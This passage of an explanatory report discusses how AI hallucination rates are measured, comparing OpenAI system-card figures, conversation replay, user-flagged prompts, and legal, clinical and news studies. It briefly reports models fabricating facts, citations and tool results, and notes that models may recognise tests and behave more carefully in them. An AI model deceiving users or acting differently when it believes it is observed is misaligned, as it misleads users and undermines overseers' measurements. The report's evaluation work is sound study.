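which is six times the reported 4.8%. Clustering of errors could explain part of this gap, but not all of it. At these rates, 100 responses would contain about 34 wrong claims. To fit them all into the five responses with a major error, each of those five would need about seven wrong claims, which is nearly every claim in a typical response. Most of the gap must therefore come from counting only major errors. In the legal test by Das and colleagues, where the formula also predicted 29%, the actual share of answers with a hallucination was 20%. If errors cluster to a similar degree in ChatGPT, roughly one gpt-5-thinking response in five contained some factual error, and most of those errors were minor. Where the grader draws the line between major and minor then has a large effect on the published rate.

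The 4.8% rate also doesn't describe what a typical ChatGPT user saw in August 2025, because a router sent each message to one of the models, and OpenAI describes the faster one, gpt-5-main, as answering most questions. If gpt-5-main had answered 80% of them and each model had kept its measured rate, about 10% of responses would have contained a major error. The true figure depends on the router, which tended to send harder questions to the thinking model.

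The grader is another source of doubt. OpenAI had people check the grader's judgments of individual claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But 75% agreement is hard to reconcile with gpt-5-thinking's error rate of 4.5%. If the grader marks only 4.5% of claims as wrong, people can disagree with it on 25% of claims only by marking at least 20% as wrong themselves. The claims used in the check therefore probably contained far more errors than gpt-5-thinking's answers did, so the agreement figure does not show how accurate the 4.5% is. The check also covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it could not detect any the grader missed.

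According to the same card, gpt-5-thinking with browsing on made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on prompts from LongFact and a second public test of long answers. The highest rate for any model in OpenAI's chart of those results, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, is 5.7%, so gpt-5-thinking's must have been about 1% or lower. Its rate on real users' prompts was about four times as high. This contradicts the usual expectation that benchmark questions are harder than everyday ones. The web has plenty of information on the subjects of the public prompts but little on many of the things users ask about. Part of the difference may also come from the grading, because OpenAI used a different procedure for the public prompts.

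### The same model, measured again

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and described what appears to be the same measurement. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, the older GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and a major error in 7.3% of responses in the new results. If Aigazine copied the charts correctly, the claim-level rate was a quarter of the August figure, and the response-level rate was 1.5 times the August figure.

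| Rate for GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The measurement is more likely to have changed than the model. OpenAI warns that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch, but if the model had simply become better or worse, both rates should have moved in the same direction. A grader that splits answers into smaller claims, for example by checking every date and name separately, adds mostly correct claims to the total and lowers the claim-level rate. If it also applies the label "major" more freely, the response-level rate rises. A different set of prompts could also have contributed. Both pairs of figures can still be correct, but the difference between them does not measure progress.

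Comparisons within one round of measurement are safer, but the settings still matter. Aigazine reports hallucination rates of 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which cites Mashable's report of OpenAI's documents, gives rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without browsing. On these second-hand figures, GPT-5.1 hallucinated less than GPT-5 without browsing but more with it.

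OpenAI's descriptions of the improvement also differed. The December card described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. That figure came from tests using the highest reasoning setting and a search tool, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models checking the responses may also make mistakes.

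The December card also reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These appear to be claim-level rates, which understate the chance that a response contains an error. Across all topics, the claim-level rate was 0.8%, but 5.8% of responses contained a major error.

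### Replaying old conversations

A developer can randomly sample a model's live answers only after releasing it, but can estimate a rate earlier by replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a conversation from the previous model's traffic, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model labels the replies. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

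The category in their list closest to hallucination is "fabricated facts". It is much narrower than hallucination, because it covers only replies that present something as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it is not. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the replay predicted 127 such replies per 100,000, and the real traffic contained 322. The previous model's rate was 268, so assuming no change would have given a better forecast.

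Replay did better when behaviour changed a lot, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Over three releases, its forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 1.75. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem has become ten times as common, but not to confirm that a hallucination rate has fallen from 5% to 4%.

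To find out why forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The model and prompts were the same, so any difference from the live rate had to come from the replay environment. The largest errors came mostly from this environment, for example from tools that behaved differently than in the live product. Outdated prompts mattered less. For factual questions, web search is a problem because a search repeated weeks later can return different pages.

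Models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave more carefully in one. This seems less likely with replay than with benchmarks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5% of the replayed conversations and 5% of the real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of those from conventional evaluations.

### Conversations that users flagged

Many chatbots let users report bad answers. These reports are an easy way to collect difficult questions, but they can't supply an overall hallucination rate on their own. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, 5,000 of them wrong, and users flag 2% of the wrong answers and 0.1% of the right ones. The operator receives 100 flags on wrong answers and 95 on right ones, so about half of the flagged answers are wrong, although the service's hallucination rate is 5%. The operator can't calculate the 5% rate from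 the flags without knowing how often users flag right and wrong answers. Users also can't flag errors they don't notice, and confident falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects are the hardest to notice.

OpenAI compares models on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations. The headline figure refers to a 52.5% reduction on a separate sample of high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

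These percentages could come from very different underlying error rates. The gap between 33% and 18% for GPT-5.4 could mean that nearly every response in the set contained several errors, so that removing a third of them still left most responses with at least one. The gap could also arise if GPT-5.4 wrote longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that its answers on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, averaged 3,311 characters, 24% more than GPT-5.2's 2,676. If its answers to the flagged prompts also contained 24% more claims, each a third less likely to be false, the number of false claims per response would fall by only 17%, and the underlying error rate could be low.

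A comparison on flagged prompts can also favour the newer model unfairly. If two equally good models tend to fail on different questions, and all the flags come from users of the older one, the set will consist largely of questions that model tends to get wrong, and the newer model will look better. Having both models generate new answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the older model is likely to fail again on many of the same questions. A fair set would draw equally on flags from users of both models.

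The GPT-5.2 card shows how much deception rates on hard prompts can differ from those on ordinary traffic. Deception here includes fabricated facts and citations, invented tool results and overconfidence. OpenAI measured it both on live traffic and on prompts resembling those that had caused deception before.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% | 79% |
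| Prompts resembling past failures | 11.8% | 5.4% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 had the lower hallucination rate in both samples, but the rate on hard prompts was 1.5 times the live rate for one model and 3.4 times for the other, so an operator can't use a fixed multiplier to convert a rate on hard prompts into an overall rate.

Tests sometimes mispredict even whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the live rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven cases, and replayed ordinary conversations did so in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither model produced any violations. These cases concern content such as hate and harassment, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination. GPT-5.4 provides a closer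 example. It did better than GPT-5.2 on flagged prompts, yet its live rate of fabricated facts was 20% higher. The flagged comparison alone would not have revealed this increase, though the two results are compatible because the live rate counts only falsehoods that the model's reasoning had identified as false.

### A rate that changed within a day

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI published absolute figures from an internal hallucination test. They did not stay the same for long. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, compared archived copies of the launch announcement:

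| Version of the announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copies, 3 September | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% |
| Later that afternoon | 9.4% | 2% | 79% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is small for a test on which models score 80%, but about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late revisions are not unusual, but that companies should report what changed in the measurement.

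Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made the more basic criticism that the model's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. That number matters because a fall from 4.2% to 2% means 11 fewer errors in a test of 500 items and 1,100 fewer in a test of 50,000. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, since Artificial Analysis also found a large drop between the two models on its own questions, but how often either model misleads ChatGPT's users is much less certain.

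### Complaints and app reviews

Unlike a flagged conversation, an app review that complains of "made-up answers" usually comes without a transcript, so nobody can check whether the answer was false or the user disliked a correct one. Reviews also don't show how many answers the app gave. If 2% of an app's reviews mention false answers, that is a share of the people who chose to write a review, and the app's hallucination rate could be 0.5% or 20%. Most people who receive a false answer either don't notice it or don't report it.

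Reviews and complaints can still reveal kinds of error that graders have no category for, especially errors that cost someone money or waste their time. A sudden rise in complaints after an update is a reason to take a proper sample. A lack of complaints, like a lack of flags, is poor evidence of accuracy.

### A finance chatbot in a field test

Measurements from outside the large AI companies are rare. The real conversations that Ren and colleagues labelled date from 2023. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent figure for a specialised application. It mainly presents a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in Korean financial conversations, but also reports on an internal field test of a deployed RAG chatbot at a financial company.

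Human assessors evaluated 2,265 of the chatbot's responses and flagged 960 as errors of some kind, including outdated documents and answers that were too long. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed hallucinations in 224. The researchers extrapolated to the whole set:

(960 ÷ 2,265) × (224 ÷ 434) ≈ 21.9%

This assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of all 960. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 contained a hallucination and 33% if all of them did. It also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the 1,305 responses they passed, and any they missed would raise the rate.

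Cho and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than this report does. They include refusals to answer when the documents contained the answer, and answers that missed the point of the question. Leaving out both kinds lowers the estimate to about 19%. Some of the flagged errors involved attempts to manipulate the chatbot, so the testers probably challenged it more than ordinary customers would.

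In 65 of the 224 confirmed cases (29%), the chatbot answered although the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. Another 73 involved invented details. Only 22 were wrong numbers, which people might expect to be the most common error in finance. An operator with these results would do better to improve retrieval and teach the system to decline to answer than to add a check on its figures.

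The field test also gives some idea of how much a benchmark can understate errors. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions from the researchers' benchmark, 3.5% and 5.2% of their responses, respectively, contradicted the documents, added unsupported material or missed the point. The comparable estimate for the deployed chatbot is about 14%. The benchmark supplied the relevant passage whenever a question was answerable, but the chatbot had to find it. The comparison is rough, because the chatbot may have used a different model, and a language model graded the benchmark answers while experts judged the chatbot's.

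### Who can read the logs

People tell chatbots about their health, their money and their employers, so operators restrict who can read the conversations, which also affects which ones can be studied. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT business accounts, employees' conversations, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and traffic from other companies' applications built on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files.

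Each exclusion removes a kind of hallucination from the sample as well as a group of users. Without attachments, the sample contains few requests to summarise a contract or a medical report, the requests most likely to produce faithfulness errors. Without other companies' applications, it contains nothing from the RAG chatbots built on the same models. If people use temporary chats for sensitive questions, health and legal problems will be underrepresented too. Removing personal details can also make an answer impossible to check. A grader can't tell whether advice about a benefit was right if the software has deleted the user's age and town.

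Outsiders usually can't see the logs. OpenAI acknowledges that often only it has access to the most informative evidence about its models' behaviour. As a result, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement that produced the 4.5%. Cho and colleagues published only totals from their field test because the conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot.

The main substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models and compared the results with real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time,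 compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use WildChat to look for large differences between companies' models, but not to verify a published hallucination rate.

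## How people check answers for hallucinations

Software now does much of the work of deciding which answers are wrong, but developers test the software against human judgements. In a human evaluation, people read answers one at a time and label them according to written rules, called a rubric. The choice of rubric can change the measured hallucination rate more than tenfold.

### From an answer to a label

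Assessors usually know the subject. Doctors check clinical notes, government experts check GOV.UK Chat, annotators work for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, and tutors review AI messages to pupils. Assessors need the source text next to the answer to find faithfulness errors, and a reference answer or time to research the question to find factuality errors. An assessor who sees only the answer can do little more than judge whether it sounds right.

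The rubric sets whether assessors mark whole answers, sentences or individual claims, and this choice changes the hallucination rate. Suppose a chatbot tells the 68-year-old woman from the earlier example, "You are old enough for the Home Heating Grant. It pays £400 a year, in November." The official page lists £300 and no month. An assessor who marks whole answers records one hallucinated answer out of one. Marking by sentence gives one out of two, and marking by claim gives two out of three (the amount and the month). The answer also leaves out the savings limit, which is counted only if the rubric has a separate label for omissions.

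Some rubrics also grade severity, for example by calling an error major if it could change what the reader does. The missing savings limit is major under this rule, because the woman may apply for money she can't get. The wrong amount is harder to grade, because she would probably still apply if told £300, but she might spend £400 she doesn't have. Assessors will disagree about cases like this unless the rubric includes worked examples.

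Careful studies use double marking, in which two people label the same answer separately. If they disagree, a third person, often a more senior one, decides. This catches errors that only one of the first two people noticed. If both miss an error, the third person doesn't review the answer, and it stays in the data labeled as correct.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two assessors give the same label. It is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who passed almost everything without reading it would nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

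κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each assessor had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two assessors label 100 answers:

| | Second assessor: hallucinated | Second assessor: sound | Total |
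|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First assessor: sound | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "hallucinated" with probability 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 and "sound" with probability 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so *p*ₑ is 0.804. Kappa is then

(0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

The 90% agreement comes mostly from answers that both assessors judged sound. At least one assessor flagged 16 answers, and both flagged only six of them. The hallucination rate is 6% if it includes only the answers both flagged and 16% if it includes every answer either flagged, so it depends heavily on how disagreements are settled.

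Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If both assessors had labelled half the answers hallucinated and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between studies with very different error rates. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two assessors can make the same mistakes.

### Commercial legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three RAG products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. The companies had advertised that their products avoided hallucinations or gave "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without any documents.

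The researchers, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 questions and preregistered them in March 2024, depositing them in a public registry before the test so that they could not later pick the ones that made the products look bad. Between March and May 2024, they pasted each question by hand into each of the three legal products.

Their rubric has two steps. The assessor first decides whether the answer is correct, and any false statement makes it incorrect, "whether material to the response or not". If the answer is correct, the assessor checks whether the cited sources support it. One of the rubric's examples is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

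| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |

Refusals and irrelevant answers also count as incomplete. An answer that leaves out a relevant fact but contains nothing false counts as correct, so the hallucination rate doesn't include omissions. The rubric is stricter than a check for faithfulness errors, because an answer that accurately repeats an overruled case still fails.

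The study's published counts give these results:

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of all answers | Hallucinated share without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 | 43% | 47% |

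Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but only slightly more than half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were sound. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably increased its confident errors and made the RAG products look better by comparison.

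The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with errors occurring independently and at the same rate per word, about 25% of them would have contained an error. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap in error rates between the two products.

One of three assessors labelled each answer. A fourth, who had seen only the written rubric, then relabelled a sample of 48 and chose the same label for 41 of them (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for legal judgements, though 48 answers are too few to measure it precisely.

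The rates describe products from 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose challenging questions and don't present their rates as estimates for lawyers' everyday use. The study is strong evidence that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations from these products in 2024, but weak evidence of how often their successors hallucinate.

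### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked 450 such notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 from transcripts of mock consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes in each. Most of the experiments tested different instructions or ways of organising the work.

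The 50 doctors recruited as reviewers had to pass a test on the marking rules. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked a sentence as hallucinated if the transcript did not support it. They then went through the transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentence that the note had left out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

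| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The omission rate looks low partly because its denominator includes every sentence in the transcript, even greetings, which don't belong in a medical record. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

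The 1.47% combines methods that worked well with some that failed, so it isn't the rate of any one product. When GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations. The two best methods produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. Those two figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best methods using the same results they reported, and a method that did well partly by luck would do worse on new consultations.

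In one experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Zero errors is therefore the wrong baseline for a note-writing tool, and a tool that hallucinates less than clinicians may still leave out more of what the patient said.

### News answers

The largest of the three studies by number of organisations is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from real audiences.

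Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding value judgements that the source did not make) and context. For each criterion, they chose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least one issue of any size in 81%.

In this study, the best match for factuality errors is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, which include altered quotations. Reports of the study sometimes treat the 45% as a hallucination rate, but that figure also counts other problems. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, including some that gave no source at all, and 14% lacked important context, which is closer to an omission. These categories overlap.

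Gemini also raised the average, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged 34%. Every question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own content where possible. Few ordinary users ask for that, and it gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something.

The journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their own organisation's reporting. But they also had a stake in the results, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and the EBU is pressing for tighter enforcement of the rules on these assistants. What counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement, and assessors without a stake might have judged differently, though this doesn't invalidate the ratings.

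The BBC published an earlier, similar study in February 2025. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one. EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help because the assistants of mid-2025 are now several generations old.

### Why one study finds 1.5% and another 45%

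| Study | Unit | What the main rate counts | Material | Main rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools | Answer | Any false statement or unsupportive citation | 202 challenging legal questions | 17% to 33% |
| Clinical notes | Sentence | Any statement the transcript does not support | Mock consultations | 1.47% |
| News answers | Answer | A significant problem of any of five kinds | 30 questions from news audiences | 45% |

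The news rate is about 30 times the clinical rate, but most of that gap disappears when the two studies are made more comparable.

The hallucination rate depends most on whether it is counted per sentence or per whole output. The clinical notes average 29 sentences, so a small rate per sentence becomes a large rate per note. The 25 notes written from extracted facts contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Even if all 25 had at least one and the other 137 hallucinations were each in a different note, only 162 of the 450 notes would be affected, so the rate per note is at most 36%. If the errors fell at random within each of the two groups of notes, the rate would be about 31%. The legal study fails a whole answer for any false statement, and by that rule the clinical notes would look about as unreliable as the Westlaw tool.

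Severity explains much of the remaining difference between the news and clinical rates. The news rate counts only significant issues, so the closest clinical equivalent is the share of notes with a major hallucination, which was at most 19% (84 notes). The news rate falls to 20% when only accuracy problems are counted.

The 19% and 20% figures are close partly by coincidence. The clinical figure is an upper limit, and the tasks were very different, because GPT-4 was given the whole transcript while the news assistants had to find their own sources. But a reader who concluded from the 1.47% and 45% figures that AI is 30 times more reliable in medicine than in news would be badly wrong.

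The choice of questions can also double or halve a rate. The Westlaw tool hallucinated in 17% of its answers to simple factual questions, such as who wrote a judgment, and in 41% of its answers to questions that depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. In the news study, journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% within that field.

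### Errors that assessors miss

The hardest errors to spot are fluent and come with a genuine citation. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real, but it is the one in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. An assessor who only confirms that the case exists will miss the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases for this reason. The Westlaw tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no citation to check.

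Working conditions can make reviewers miss more hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note, so doctors who worked faster earned more per hour. Checking an average note meant reading its 29 or so sentences and about 110 sentences of transcript. The software highlighted the transcript passages that most closely matched each sentence, which saves time but could encourage a doctor to accept a near match. For example, "no chest pain" closely resembles "chest pain". Of the 191 hallucinations the doctors found, 56 were reversals of this kind, and it is not known how many others they missed.

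Hallucination rates measured by people may therefore be too low, as OpenAI's comparison of people with its grading model also suggested. An evaluator can estimate how many errors assessors miss by planting known errors among the answers and counting how many they find.

### Unsupported but true

Experts also disagree about statements that are true but missing from the source, such as the remark that the heating grant arrives in November. Two collections of human-labelled answers handle these statements differently.

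*RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the exact hallucinated words in each answer and separated conflicts with the source from "baseless" additions, and evident cases from subtle ones. The November remark would be a baseless addition, and probably a subtle one. These distinctions are easily lost when someone turns the markings into a rate. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses 5,767 of the answers to test a detection method, counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a marking of any type. The resulting rates run from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. An answer with a harmless addition raises these rates as much as one that flatly contradicts its source.

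*FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labelled summaries, has two labels for borderline statements. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that "benign" means a statement is not in the article but is supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" means the classification is unclear. Agreement between assessors on these two labels was low, probably partly because assessors must know that a statement is true to label it "benign", and people know different things. The choice of articles also contributed, because the researchers picked those for which detection software had given the most conflicting results. Assessors would probably agree more often about ordinary answers.

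Reporting borderline cases separately is better than forcing every case into a yes or no. If 8 of 100 summaries contain a clear hallucination, 7 others contain only benign additions and 5 others only questionable ones, the rate ranges from 8% to 20% depending on the definition. Readers who have all three numbers can calculate the rate that suits their use. A hospital may want to count benign additions, because a statement that is true of most patients may be false of the patient in the summary.

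### What checking costs

The clinical study's first round of marking cost about £4,500 if each of the two doctors received £5 per note, not counting the senior clinician's time. It covered only 25 notes per method, too few to compare good methods with each other. Asgari and colleagues report that one change of instructions reduced major hallucinations by 75%, but this was a drop from four to one. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time.

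The labour of checking answers by hand has limited other studies too. It kept the *FaithBench* team from covering different sizes of the same model. Magesh and colleagues graded all 808 answers by hand. They also had to collect the 606 answers from the legal products by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated access. Asgari and colleagues call human marking of large volumes "expensive and unsustainable", and suggest that language models do the first screening while clinicians inspect a sample of the results.

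## How software checks answers for hallucinations

Software can check an answer for less than one US cent, so developers can use it on thousands of answers that would be too expensive to have a doctor or a journalist read. Most checkers that work from evidence follow the procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). One language model splits the answer into claims, a search component fetches evidence for each claim, a second model labels each claim as supported or not supported, and a last step combines the labels.

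### One answer, step by step

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example replies, "You can claim the Home Heating Grant if you are 66 or over and your savings are below £10,000. It pays £300 a year, in November." A checker works through it as follows:

1. It splits the answer into three claims: who can get the grant, that "it" pays £300 a year, and that "it" pays in November.
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, replacing "it" with "the Home Heating Grant".
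3. It finds evidence for each claim, in this case the grant's official page.
4. It compares each claim with the evidence. The page supports the first two claims but doesn't give a month.
5. It adds up the results.

The usual total is the faithfulness score:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The answer scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, and its claim-level hallucination rate is the remaining 33%.

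The first sentence is easy to split badly, because it joins two conditions that must both hold. A model that makes every claim as short as possible might produce this list instead:

| Claim | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|
| People aged 66 or over can claim the Home Heating Grant. | No, they also need savings below £10,000 |
| People with savings below £10,000 can claim the Home Heating Grant. | No, they also need to be 66 or over |
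| The Home Heating Grant pays £300 a year. | Yes |
| The Home Heating Grant pays in November. | No |

The score drops to 25%, although the answer is the same. A bad split can also hide an error. If the chatbot had said the grant was for people with savings *above* £10,000, splitting the answer into "the grant pays £300 a year" and "the grant has a savings threshold of £10,000" would produce two supported claims, and the check would miss the mistake. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns about this kind of split, in which the claims are true but misrepresent the original.

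Such failures seem to be rare in simple text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context. But the answers were biographies and descriptions of science and geography topics. Benefit rules full of conditions and exceptions are probably harder to split into claims.

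Even when the software splits an answer into claims perfectly, the formula doesn't account for omissions. An abstention contains no claims, so its score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and the evaluator has to count it separately.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What it needs | Main cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | A source text or reference answer | One run of a small model per claim | Errors in the source |
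| LLM judge with the source | The source and a set of instructions | One or more calls to a language model per answer | Errors in the source |
| LLM judge with web search | A search tool | Searches and model calls for every claim | Falsehoods that websites repeat, and errors about private documents |
| Repeated sampling | Several more answers from the same model | Often 5 to 10 times the cost of the answer | Errors the model makes every time |

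An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Given the official page and a claim, it returns "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral". The claim that the grant pays £400 contradicts the page, and the claim about November is neutral. Both claims fail a strict faithfulness check.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this tool on factuality errors. They collected 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. One person labelled all 900, looking facts up where necessary and failing an answer only if it contained something false. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81). By the first person's labels, 401 answers contained a hallucination. The entailment classifier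 caught 395 of them, a sensitivity (the share of real errors caught) of 98.5%. But it also failed 468 of the 499 correct answers, a specificity (the share of sound answers passed) of only 6%, because a reference answer of a few words can't support a full sentence.

Entailment-style checkers do much better with a full document. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of about 29,000 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets, including *RAGTruth*. It is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gets 50%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that MiniCheck-7B, a small checker, scored 77.4%, slightly above GPT-4o's 75.9%. But MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, so an operator who chose it for its LLM-AggreFact score might do no better than guessing on scientific text.

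### Judges that read the source

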